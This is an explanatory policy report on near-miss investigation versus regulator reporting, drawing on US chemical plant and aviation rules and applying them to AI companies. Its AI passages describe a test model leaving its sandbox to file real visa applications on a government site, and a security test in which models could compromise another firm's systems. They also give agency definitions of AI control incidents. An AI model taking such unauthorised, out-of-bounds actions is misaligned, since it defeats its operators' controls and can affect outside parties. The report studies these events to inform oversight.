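# Near-misses at AI companies: mandated internal investigation or reports to a regulator?

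## What are the two ways of making firms learn from near-misses?

A near-miss is an event that could reasonably have led to serious harm but did not. Chemical plants, airlines and nuclear operators study near-misses to prevent accidents, and governments can require them to do so in two ways. An internal investigation duty requires a firm to record and investigate its own near-misses and keep the records, without sending them to anyone by default. An external reporting duty requires the firm to send a report to a regulator or another outside body within a set time. The law can also make a firm's internal records inspectable, which means a regulator may demand or examine them.

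Governments now face the same choice for artificial intelligence. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live US government website. The White House's AI task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. That instruction is a clear example of external reporting. Older industries have decades of experience with both designs, and with the difficulty that most of the events to be investigated or reported hurt nobody.

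### Hazard, near-miss and accident

A near-miss might begin when the level gauge sticks on a storage tank of flammable liquid. An operator who trusts the gauge keeps pumping, the relief valve opens, and a cloud of vapour drifts across the yard. The wind thins the cloud before anything ignites it, and no one is hurt.

The hazard is the standing condition that can do damage, here the liquid itself and the faulty gauge that makes its escape more likely. The release is the near-miss. If a truck had started its engine in the wrong place, the same release would have been an accident, an event that causes harm. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, arrange these in a sequence and add a stage between hazard and event called a situation, when circumstances expose the hazard. In this case, the situation is the operator filling the tank while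 relying on a gauge that no longer moves.

Everything within the firm's control failed just as it would have before an explosion, and only the wind and the truck were different. The firm can therefore examine the failure after losing only some vapour, which is the basic reason for studying near-misses. Near-misses are also plentiful. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The National Safety Council adds in *Near Miss and Hazard Reporting* that near-misses give insight into latent problems, which are faults present in a system before anything triggers them.

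Firms do not automatically learn from a near-miss, though. *Using near Misses to Improve Risk Management Decisions* (2013), a talk at a chemical engineers' safety congress, cited research in which people saw near-misses as successes and then took more risk. The tank operator may well conclude that overfilling is less dangerous than the manual suggests.

### Heinrich's triangle and its critics

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention, estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle and concluded that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base would also reduce the major injuries at the tip. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) supports the shape itself, noting a rough pyramid in most countries' accident statistics, including those of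 the EU.

The lesson is much less certain. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, went through all four editions of Heinrich's book and found that nobody can check the ratio, because the underlying data are missing. Heinrich also changed his description of the data between editions without explaining why. In the first edition the 330 accidents "all have the same cause", in the second they are similar, and by the third they are of the same kind and involve the same person. Manuele gives the counter-example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey, and who would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt if Heinrich's ratio held.

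Heinrich also used "major injury" much more broadly than most people who quote the ratio assume. He counted any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and the great majority of these were neither deaths nor fractures. The ratio therefore does not estimate how many near-misses precede a disaster.

Manuele's main objection is that rare, severe events tend to have causes that seldom appear in the data on frequent ones, so a firm can eliminate slips and cut fingers and remain just as likely to have an explosion. US workers' compensation claims are consistent with this. Between 1999 and 2003, claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. The one exception Manuele allows is that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a large source of energy is present, such as powered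 vehicles or live current.

A study of US mines gives that exception some support. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether events in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Each additional no-injury event was associated with 8% higher odds of a death the next year, or 2% higher after controlling for hours worked and other kinds of injury. With the same controls, no-injury events still predicted deaths, but injuries that kept a worker off the job for some days no longer did.

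Yorio and Moore speculate that the explanation may lie in which no-injury events a mine has to report. About three-quarters of the 22,140 in the sample were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone. Yorio and Moore also found no fixed ratio between minor events and deaths, and they expect fewer minor events to reduce deaths only by "an unknown proportion". The 2% effect is small, it is a correlation, and the mines supplied the data themselves. Still, it suggests that a near-miss law should select events by the harm they could have caused, with little regard for how common they are. At a refinery, for example, investigators can learn far more about explosions from an unlit vapour cloud than from a stubbed toe.

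### Five steps, and who takes them

ESREDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European safety association, warns that learning from events takes several steps and is not as simple as people think. Phimister, Oktem, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2003), in *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry*, identified seven stages after more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. Five are enough to compare the two duties: detecting the event, recording it, investigating it, correcting its causes, and sharing the lesson with others who face the same risk.

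Under both duties, the firm has to detect and record near-misses itself, because the regulator has no staff on site when they happen. A duty to report externally also requires the firm to prepare a second record in the regulator's format and by a deadline.

Investigation is harder to do well. A root cause analysis goes past the immediate error to the management or design failures behind it. Manuele describes a worker who died after entering an enclosed area full of toxic gas without first testing the air. The worker had broken a rule, but supervisors had condoned the practice, the gas alarm had been deteriorating for years, and management had refused an auditor's advice to replace it and then cut the maintenance staff by a third. An investigation that stops at the worker's error ends in retraining. Many investigations do stop there or close to it. Manuele examined more than 1,700 investigation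 reports and judged the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them. An internal investigation duty legally requires the firm to look for the underlying causes. A reporting duty can also require this, and some regulators investigate selected events themselves, but a duty only to report doesn't require anyone to find the causes.

In either case the firm has to make the correction, since it owns the gauge and writes the filling procedure. A proper corrective action has a person responsible for it, a deadline and a record of completion. A regulator that already has a report can press for such an action early, while one that relies on inspections can only check afterwards whether the firm completed it.

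The two designs differ most in how widely lessons are shared. If firms only have to investigate internally, nobody outside the firm hears about the sticking gauge by default, and another plant with the same model of gauge keeps relying on it. A regulator that receives reports can warn that plant, provided it has the staff to read the reports, sort them and publish what they contain.

| | Internal investigation duty | External reporting duty |
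|---|---|---|
| Where the record sits | With the firm, open to inspectors if the law says so | With the regulator, usually as well as the firm |
| Who judges the event's importance | The firm, subject to later review | The firm first, against a legal threshold; then the regulator |
| When the regulator learns of it | At an inspection, after an accident, or never | Within the deadline |
| Whether other firms learn of it | Only if the firm or an inspector passes it on | If the regulator analyses and publishes it |

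The firm's initial judgement of an incident matters even when the law requires a report. Wei and Heim cite research on US states that exempted companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen.

Neither design works for an event that the firm never notices. If no person or sensor detects it, the firm has nothing to record or report, and a shorter deadline or a larger fine will not change that. AI companies have already had this problem. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security test without enough safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not come to light before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). A law of either kind therefore needs a separate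 requirement that firms look for near-misses.

Most real regimes also mix the two designs. In the nine US industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, compulsory reports generally cover severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. The US aviation regulator alone has at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, dispatchers, technicians and others, according to the longer version of Wei and Heim (2025). Compulsory reporting can also cover less severe events. US mines must report an unplanned roof fall, a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes after discovery or a failure of hoisting equipment, even when it injures nobody. So in practice, legislators mostly have to decide which events firms must report to the regulator at once and which they can keep in their own files for an inspector to find.

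### Management-based regulation

A law that requires firms to investigate their own near-misses is a form of management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this approach from two more familiar ones. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods, such as two independent gauges on every tank. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on the vapour that may escape in a year, and lets the firm decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation instead requires the firm to plan, which means finding its own hazards, choosing its own controls, checking that they work and repairing them when they fail.

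US food safety rules, for example, require a meat or poultry processor to plan how it will control contamination. The plan must identify the points in production where control is possible and set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. When a reading breaches the limit, the processor must find and remove the cause, prevent a repeat and keep the spoiled product off the market, which is in effect a near-miss investigation. Inspectors can review the plan and all related records, but they do not approve the plan in advance. Process safety management, the US workplace rule for sites with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals, works in much the same way.

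Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work best when firms differ from one another or change quickly, so that no single technical rule fits them all, and when the government cannot cheaply measure the outcome it cares about. Rare disasters meet the second condition almost by definition, because a regulator has very little to measure at a plant that has never exploded. The firm understands its own process better than any official does, and the law tries to use that knowledge.

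The difficulty is that firms left alone, Coglianese and Lazer assume, will not bear the full cost of protecting the public or reveal what they know. Some laws of this kind require very little. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, but does not require them to follow the plans. A near-miss law that required an investigation but no corrective action would have the same weakness. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe the government's remaining job as overseeing whether the firm's internal management is adequate. For near-misses, that is hard to do without records that an inspector can open.

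Reporting duties can also fit this scheme. Coglianese and Lazer count a disclosure rule as a simple form of management-based regulation when it is meant to make managers more aware of how their firm affects the public.

### The terms for AI

Many of the AI events now in dispute involve an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own to pursue a goal someone has set. An agent usually consists of a model and software that gives the model tools. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers often run evaluations in a sandbox, a computer system meant to keep the model's actions from reaching anything outside it. The transcript is the log of what the model read, wrote and did during a run, and is the closest AI equivalent of the tank's pressure record. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, as the law under discussion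 defines them. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or service without having trained the model.

The visa episode shows how these work together. Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed.

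Whether that was a near-miss depends on the definition. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, that bases its definitions on control. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's rules or safeguards, whether or not this affects anyone outside. A control near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but stopped short of one. The visa filings were probably a full incident under these definitions, but at most a near-miss if an incident requires serious harm. A law on near-misses has to specify which standard applies, because many events that count as incidents under the agencies' definition will have harmed nobody.

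## What does US chemical safety law require after a near-miss, and has it worked?

US chemical safety law has required firms to investigate near-misses since 1992. The process safety management (PSM) rule covers any incident that resulted in a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have resulted in" one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued the rule and enforces it. Firms investigate incidents themselves and must keep records open to inspection, so the rule is a 34-year test of mandatory internal investigation.

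OSHA proposed its process safety management rule in July 1990, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed more than 2,000 people and an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas had killed more than 20. Four months later Congress ordered the agency to issue such a rule and listed 14 elements it had to contain, including a duty to investigate every incident that caused or could have caused a major accident. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), published with the final rule, gives the agency's reasons for the duty. An investigation would identify the chain of events behind an incident, and the firm could use the findings to correct the causes and improve its next analysis of the plant's hazards.

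### The duty, clause by clause

The rule, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002), covers any process with a set quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 100 pounds of phosgene, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid or gas. Its exemptions include flammable liquid in an unpressurised storage tank, if the liquid stays below its boiling point without refrigeration. A tank with a sticking gauge could therefore overflow without the duty applying.

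Paragraph (m) of the rule requires firms to investigate any incident that resulted in, or could reasonably have resulted in, a "catastrophic release". The rule defines this as a major uncontrolled emission, fire or explosion that involves a highly hazardous chemical and seriously endangers workers. OSHA first proposed the term "major accident", but replaced it after several companies complained that "major" was undefined. The National Solid Waste Management Association objected that the word "could" made the trigger subjective and wanted firms to investigate every unintended release, but OSHA kept the word. The firm therefore first judges whether an incident could have been catastrophic, and paragraph (m) does not require it to record its reasons if it decides the incident was not serious enough.

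The firm must start investigating as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after the incident. Monsanto, a chemical company, argued that this was too strict for near-misses, because people often don't realise how dangerous one was until more than 48 hours later. OSHA replied that it saw no reason to set different limits for a death and a near-miss, and that firms only had to start the investigation within 48 hours, not finish it. It wanted investigations to start while memories were fresh and the scene was undisturbed. This does not fully answer Monsanto's objection, because the 48 hours run from the incident itself. A firm that recognises a near-miss on the fifth day is already late, which gives it a reason not to acknowledge the near-miss.

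The investigation team must include at least one person who knows the process, others with the skills to investigate, and a contractor's employee if the incident involved the contractor's work. Some participants in the rulemaking wanted OSHA to require a workers' representative on the team, but OSHA left that choice to the employer.

In its report, the team must record when the incident happened and when it started investigating, describe what took place, and list the contributing factors and any recommendations. A few companies saw no point in recording the start date, but OSHA kept it to check that firms began investigating promptly. The clause does not explicitly require root causes, so a report that lists operator error as the contributing factor and recommends retraining could satisfy it.

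Next the firm must "promptly address and resolve" the findings and document what it did. OSHA's draft had required firms to implement the recommendations, but many companies objected that some would prove inappropriate on further study. OSHA agreed, so a firm may reject a recommendation if it records how it resolved the matter. Paragraph (m) also doesn't require a schedule for completing corrections after an incident, although the rule requires a written one for corrections that result from a firm's regular hazard analysis.

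The firm must then review the report with workers whose jobs are relevant to the findings, including contractors. The draft would have covered everyone working in the facility where the incident occurred, but Kodak pointed out that some large sites have thousands of employees working on unrelated processes. The paragraph does not require the firm to tell its other sites or other companies.

Finally, the firm must keep the report for five years. Some companies wanted three, but OSHA chose five because firms must also update their hazard analysis every five years, and that analysis has to cover previous incidents with catastrophic potential. The report should therefore still be available for the next update.

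Audits and inspections are also meant to keep firms honest. At least every three years, the firm must audit its compliance with the whole rule, document its response to each finding and keep the last two audit reports. One person who knows the process can do the audit, and the rule doesn't require that person to be independent of the firm. By law, employers must also make required records available to the government, but OSHA looks at them only during an open investigation of a particular employer, according to its *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2026), a filing that justifies the rule's paperwork. When companies worried in 1992 that inspections would expose their trade secrets, OSHA answered that federal employees who disclose such secrets without authority commit a crime.

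### Reports that leave the firm

Firms must tell the government about an event mainly when it has hurt someone. An employer has eight hours to report a work-related death to OSHA, and 24 hours to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone, adopted a rule in 2020 giving firms eight hours to report releases that kill, seriously injure or cause substantial property damage. Environmental law bases reporting requirements on the quantity released as well as on harm, and the threshold for the solvent hexane is 5,000 pounds. A flammable cloud that stays under the threshold and disperses without igniting generally appears only in the firm's own records.

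The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also runs the Risk Management Program, which is meant to protect people outside the plant. Covered sites send EPA a plan that describes their chemicals, accident history and worst possible release, and they update it every five years or after a major accident. For the most dangerous class of site, the programme's prevention duties resemble OSHA's, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). EPA therefore learns about a site's worst possible accident, but not how often the site has near-misses.

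EPA considered defining "near miss" in its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), a major revision of the programme. Companies and campaigners disagreed over whether it should, and the agency's *Response to Comments* discusses both a definition for the programme and a universal one. The final rule required root cause analysis after accidents that had done serious harm, but it included neither definition. Firms under both programmes still have to decide what "could reasonably have resulted" in a catastrophe. One refinery may count every opening of a relief valve as a near-miss, while another treats it as the valve working as designed.

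The 2024 rule may not last. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Obama administration added accident prevention rules in 2017, the first Trump administration removed many of them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and extended them in 2024. In March 2025 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the latest version, and on 24 February 2026 it proposed a replacement, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The proposal would stop requiring existing facilities to assess safer technologies, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). One of its aims is to bring the rule back in line with OSHA's, according to the federal rulemaking agenda.

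By August 2026, the comment period had closed and EPA expected to issue a final rule later that year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The 2024 rule remains law until EPA finalises a replacement. OSHA's paragraph (m) has been far more stable. The duties OSHA described in its 2026 filing match those it adopted in 1992.

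### Eight warnings at Texas City

Both programmes covered BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, operators there overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit that makes components of petrol. The tower's level transmitter misled them by showing 78% when the tower was full to overflowing, because technicians had not calibrated it for the density of the hot liquid. Their data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process.

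Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel that catches such discharges. The drum had a stack open to the air instead of a flare, which would have been safer because it burns off the vapour. Liquid poured out of the stack and formed a flammable cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found evidence of eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 that involved the same blowdown system. Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP at the end of 1998.

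| Date | What happened at the drum or stack | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 1994 | Overfilled tower, large vapour cloud | Safety investigation |
| 17 February 1994 | Leaking relief valves, vapour release | Included in the same investigation |
| 27 February 1994 | Valves opened five or six times in four hours, large cloud | Logged one small environmental release |
| 8 May 1995 | Vent valve open for over 20 hours, large cloud | Environmental investigation, which blamed operator error |
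| 4 October 1998 | Stack caught fire in a storm | No investigation or database entry |
| 16 January 1999 | Drum overflowed into the sewer, vapour cloud | No investigation or database entry |
| 23 July 2000 | Stack burned over five 12-hour shifts | No investigation or database entry |
| 25 March 2004 | Valves opened after a power loss, vapour cloud | Recorded as an environmental event, no investigation |

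The firm thus investigated three of the eight, and only two as safety incidents. All eight happened after the PSM rule took effect. The unit held about 1.5 million pounds of flammable material, well over the rule's threshold, and the Board concluded that each of the six vapour clouds could have exploded if ignited. It is hard to see how a reasonable firm could have decided that paragraph (m) did not apply to them.

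The first of these incidents closely resembled the disaster. In February 1994 a different tower in the same unit filled with liquid while a faulty level reading misled the operators, and its relief valves discharged into the same drum. Amoco investigated, and its report listed nine actions. Managers left four unfinished, and nobody signed off on the two that called for a review of the blowdown system. The report on the 1995 release did not mention the 1994 investigation. It warned against venting the tower through a valve that operators worked from the ground with a chain, but managers left the chain in place and had "open" and "closed" marked beside it. Operators still used the valve in most start-ups in the five years before the explosion.

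Amoco and BP also missed the second chance that the five-year retention period was supposed to provide. The rule required the unit's hazard analysis to address earlier incidents with catastrophic potential, but the 1998 and 2003 updates did not. By the 2003 update, the law no longer required the firm to keep the 1994 report, because the retention period had ended in 1999. Five years is a short time to keep such reports when disasters may be decades apart.

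Reporting outside the firm would not automatically have exposed the problem either, because a report can depend on the firm's own estimates, and the environmental records understated some of the releases. For the March 2004 cloud, the unit's logbook recorded that the relief valves had been open for 12 minutes, but the emissions calculation used 3.35 minutes. That gave 4,015 pounds of hexane, below the reporting threshold of 5,000. At the same rate, 12 minutes would have released about 14,000 pounds. The Board did not determine which duration was right.

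Other near-misses were less visible. In 15 of the previous 19 start-ups, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level transmitter, and in eight of them it stayed there for more than an hour. The refinery's computers stored the readings, but operators did not report them and managers did not review them. BP had a program meant to alert managers when a process left its safe limits, but nobody had activated its reporting feature or set an upper limit for the level in this tower. The Board classed these start-ups as near-misses and thought investigating them could have led to better instruments, procedures and controls.

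That may be optimistic, because the owners already knew that the drum was dangerous. In 1992 OSHA had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe and recommended connecting it to a flare, but it settled the case in 1994 and the drum stayed open to the air. Amoco planned in 1993 to replace all its drums of this kind, but dropped the project because it would have cost $400 million. In 1997 it replaced the dangerous drum with similar equipment, again without a flare. BP's engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. Another investigation would have added to the warnings that managers had declined to act on for more than a decade.

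BP also did not correct the problems that its self-audits accurately identified. A 2001 audit found many overdue actions from hazard analyses, and a 2004 audit rated the site's use of incident investigations to spot trends as "poor". At the end of 2004, the refinery had resolved only 33% of the actions arising from its process safety investigations. A rule requiring BP to fix such problems by a fixed date, with an inspector likely to check, would have been more likely to get the drum changed.

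### How often did anyone inspect?

OSHA planned to enforce the PSM rule mainly through special inspections, which it expected to take weeks or months each. Inspectors would check that a firm had each part of the programme, compare the programme with the rule, and then verify it through interviews, data samples and on-site observation.

From 1995 to March 2005, federal OSHA carried out only nine planned inspections of this kind in its eight priority industries, which had about 2,800 facilities. None of the nine was at a refinery. States that run their own workplace safety programmes did another 48, including six at refineries. Together, that is fewer than six a year, or roughly one per facility every 500 years. Federal inspectors also made 77 unplanned inspections after accidents, complaints or referrals, but these are typically shorter and cover only the possible violations already raised.

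At Texas City, EPA received a submission about the refinery's risks but did no better than OSHA, which relied on inspections. OSHA had made one planned process safety inspection before the explosion, in 1998, under a local programme. It made no planned inspection in 2004, a year in which three workers died at the refinery. EPA had the refinery's risk management plan, which described a possible release of hydrogen fluoride that could reach 25 miles, where 550,000 people lived, but it had not made a planned audit of the site.

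Part of the trouble was that OSHA relied heavily on injury rates to choose its targets. In 2004, Texas City had the lowest recorded injury rate in its history, about a third of the average for refineries. The refinery had reduced ordinary injuries while the risk of an explosion remained, which illustrates Manuele's objection to Heinrich's triangle. OSHA had recognised this problem in 1990, when it reported on the Phillips explosion and promised to take the risk of catastrophe into account.

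The other part was staffing. An official in OSHA's Houston South office told the Board that the office had the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety team, with three or four inspectors. Michigan had two inspectors for 2,800 facilities with catastrophic chemical risks. By contrast, Contra Costa County in California had five engineers who inspected each of its 48 covered sites every three years. In Britain, specialist teams spent 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections at each of the country's nine refineries.

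More frequent visits would have helped only if inspectors could find the near-misses. The refinery had no central database of them, so the Board had to piece together the eight incidents from interviews, logbooks, environmental reports and fire department records. An inspector who asked for the reports required by paragraph (m) would have seen, at best, the few events that the firm had chosen to investigate. If a firm had to log every possible near-miss, inspectors could also see which ones it had decided not to investigate.

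After the explosion, OSHA inspected the refinery, found more than 300 wilful violations, many of them breaches of the PSM rule, and fined BP over $21 million. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's figures stop in March 2005, so they do not describe OSHA's inspections today. The Board urged OSHA to find the sites at greatest risk, inspect them thoroughly and train more inspectors, and it now appears satisfied with the response. In a review two decades after the disaster, it counted 25 of its 26 recommendations as successfully closed. According to ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary*, the one still open is for OSHA to change the management of change provisions of its rule. The Board wants firms to review the safety effects of mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts, as they already do for changes to equipment.

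### What the duty costs and whether it prevents accidents

OSHA estimated in January 2026 that the PSM rule covers 8,970 existing sites, not counting those in California, Delaware and New Jersey, which had similar rules before OSHA did. It estimated that preparing an incident report, documenting the corrections and reviewing the report with workers takes 100 hours at a large site and a third of that at a small one. That time costs a large site about $6,900 per incident. The national total is 718,590 hours and $49.6 million a year, nearly two-fifths of the cost of all the rule's paperwork.

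These totals are based on one incident to investigate per site per year. OSHA took that number from its original economic analysis of the rule, and the 100 hours from comments on a 1996 filing. The blowdown drum alone produced three incidents at Texas City in February 1994, so the true number at a large refinery may be much higher. After more than three decades, OSHA still has no count of near-misses, because the rule does not require anyone to provide one. The filing also does not count inspections or citations under paragraph (m), so it does not show how often OSHA checks that firms investigate what they should.

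Evidence that the rule prevents accidents is weaker still. OSHA predicted in 1992 that it would significantly reduce deaths and injuries from chemical releases. The 2026 filing estimates the hours that firms spend but not the accidents they avoid. Texas City does not prove that the rule fails in general, because the Board investigated the refinery only after it exploded. If a refinery had investigated its first vapour cloud properly and installed a flare, the Board would have had no disaster there to study.

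Injury rates can't show whether the rule has worked either, as the refinery's 2004 record shows. A better test would compare releases at sites just above the rule's chemical thresholds with releases at similar sites just below them, using records that the firms had not classified themselves. But explosions are so rare that researchers would probably have to count smaller releases, which Amoco and BP often left out of their files.

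## How does aviation combine internal investigation with reporting?

US airlines, like chemical plants, must investigate their own incidents, but they do so as part of a larger system that also requires them to look for hazards before anything goes wrong. Safety information also goes from airlines to the government, NASA and rival airlines through several other channels. The central rule is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, imposed it on airlines through *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) and extended it to more firms through *Safety Management Systems* (2024).

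### What Part 5 requires

Every firm under Part 5 must run a safety management system (SMS), a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The current text, in eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems*, divides an SMS into four components:

- **Safety policy** sets the firm's objectives and names an accountable executive. This person must have final authority over operations and control the money and staff they need, so whoever answers for safety can also pay for it.
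- **Safety risk management** applies to new systems, changed systems and newly found hazards. The firm analyses the risk, decides whether it is acceptable and, if not, designs a control.
- **Safety assurance** means checking that the controls work, through monitoring, audits and investigations.
- **Safety promotion** covers training and telling employees about hazards.

The duty to investigate is part of safety assurance. A firm must have procedures for investigating accidents and incidents, possible breaches of safety rules or its own risk controls, and hazard warnings from outside the firm. Federal accident rules define an incident as an event other than an accident that affects or could affect the safety of operations. This definition covers far more near-misses than OSHA's process safety rule does.

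Part 5 is much less specific about how to investigate than OSHA's rule. It requires the firm to analyse its safety data, assess whether its controls are effective and correct the deficiencies it finds. It sets no deadline for starting an investigation, does not specify who should be on the team or what a report should contain, and does not mention root causes. If someone studies the data, a superficial investigation should come to light later, when the same kind of event keeps happening.

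Firms must also give employees a confidential way to report hazards and incidents and to propose solutions, "without concern of reprisal for reporting". This covers reprisals by the employer, but Part 5 does not stop the FAA from penalising a pilot who admits to breaking a rule. Separate programmes address that risk.

The firm must keep the results of its risk assessments for as long as the control remains relevant, and the results of its monitoring, audits and investigations for at least five years. Under the same rule, the Texas City refinery would have kept a risk assessment of the blowdown drum for as long as it relied on the drum, but it might not have kept the 1994 investigation report.

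On request, the firm must give the FAA "all necessary information and data" to demonstrate that its safety management system (SMS) meets the requirements. An airline might argue that it can do this without handing over every investigation file.

### What the 2024 amendment added

The amendment, announced in April 2024, covers charter airlines, commuter airlines, air tour operators and certain aircraft manufacturers (FAA, 2024). The manufacturers are mainly those that both design and build a product, along with firms that license out a design or build under such a licence. Airlines that already had an SMS had to update it by 28 May 2025. Existing charter operators, air tour operators and manufacturers have until 28 May 2027. A pilot who runs a business alone is exempt from several duties, including running a confidential reporting system.

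The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, had long supported such a rule. NTSB (2024) welcomed the amendment but wanted more action to protect all passengers. In August 2026, most charter firms had not yet said they would meet the deadline, according to Business Jet Traveler's *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (2026). They have until the deadline to send the FAA a declaration of compliance, so they may still meet it.

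The FAA also widened the definition of a hazard to include anything that could foreseeably contribute to an incident as well as an accident, according to its *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024). A firm can no longer ignore a condition on the grounds that it would only lead to a near-miss.

Another new clause requires a firm that identifies a hazard in its operating environment to notify any "interfacing person" that could address the hazard or reduce the risk. The FAA defines interfacing persons as people or organisations that contribute to the safety of the firm's own products and services. An airline would have to warn its maintenance contractor or an airport it uses, but generally not a competitor that flies the same aircraft. Under a similar rule, the plant with the sticking gauge would have to warn the gauge's manufacturer, and other plants would hear only if the manufacturer told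 them.

Manufacturers that hold both the design and production approvals for a product must also send the FAA, every six months, a summary of their employees' confidential reports. Airlines do not have to do this.

### From a bad landing to a new procedure

Suppose an airliner comes in to land too high and too fast. Pilots call this an unstable approach, and airline procedures generally call for abandoning the landing and trying again. The captain lands anyway, touching down far along the runway and stopping near its end. The aircraft is undamaged, and the passengers notice only hard braking.

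The captain files a confidential report that evening. The airline may also find the event without the report, because many large airlines routinely analyse data from their aircraft's flight recorders. This can reveal events that a captain doesn't report because the landing seemed to go well enough. Part 5 also requires firms to analyse the data they collect, which BP's managers failed to do with the start-up readings at Texas City.

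An investigator then interviews the crew and learns that air traffic control kept the aircraft high to avoid other traffic and changed its runway at the last minute. The first officer was still reprogramming the flight computer when they should have been checking the speed. The airline reviews a year of its flights and finds that unstable approaches are several times more common on this runway than elsewhere. The captain made a mistake, but late runway changes had made the same mistake more likely for many other crews.

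The airline has now identified a new hazard, so it must go through safety risk management. It considers telling pilots to refuse any runway change below a certain altitude. Before adopting this rule, it must evaluate whether the remaining risk would be acceptable, including the risk that more refusals will lead to more aborted landings in crowded airspace. It also has to notify the air traffic controllers, who could reduce the risk by assigning runways earlier.

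If the airline adopts the new procedure, it must tell its pilots what changed and why. It then monitors the data from that runway. If unstable approaches remain as common as before, the procedure has failed and the airline must return to the risk assessment.

The airline can do all this without sending a report to the inspectors who oversee it. Its warning goes to air traffic controllers, most of whom work for the FAA, but in a different part of the agency from the inspectors. An inspector might learn about the landing by asking for the file, but would otherwise have to hear about it through one of the other channels.

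### The channels out of the airline

| Channel | Who sends what | Who receives it | What protection the sender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident and serious incident notices | The aircraft's operator must notify accidents and listed incidents immediately | NTSB | No immunity from penalties |
| Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Employees describe safety events, including their own mistakes | A committee from the airline, the union and the FAA | No FAA penalty if the committee accepts the report |
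| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | The firm admits its own violation | FAA | Usually a letter in place of a fine, if the firm fixes the problem |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others describe safety events | NASA | Anonymity, and usually no penalty for an unintentional violation |
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | Airlines contribute flight data and employee reports | A shared database, run for the FAA by the non-profit MITRE | The database hides identities, and the FAA may not use it for penalties |

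Only the first of these is compulsory. An accident, for this purpose, involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The list of serious incidents includes events that may hurt no one, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls or an airliner landing on a taxiway, but it does not include the captain's unstable approach. The operator has to send a full written report on a listed incident only if the NTSB asks for one.

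ASAP would be the most useful channel for the captain. Each programme is set up by a written agreement and has a review committee, normally with one member each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what should follow, such as extra training or a change in procedure. It excludes reports that involve crime, drug or alcohol misuse, or deliberate falsification. ASAP falls between internal investigation and reporting to a regulator, because an FAA official learns about the event and can argue for a correction while the airline still runs the investigation.

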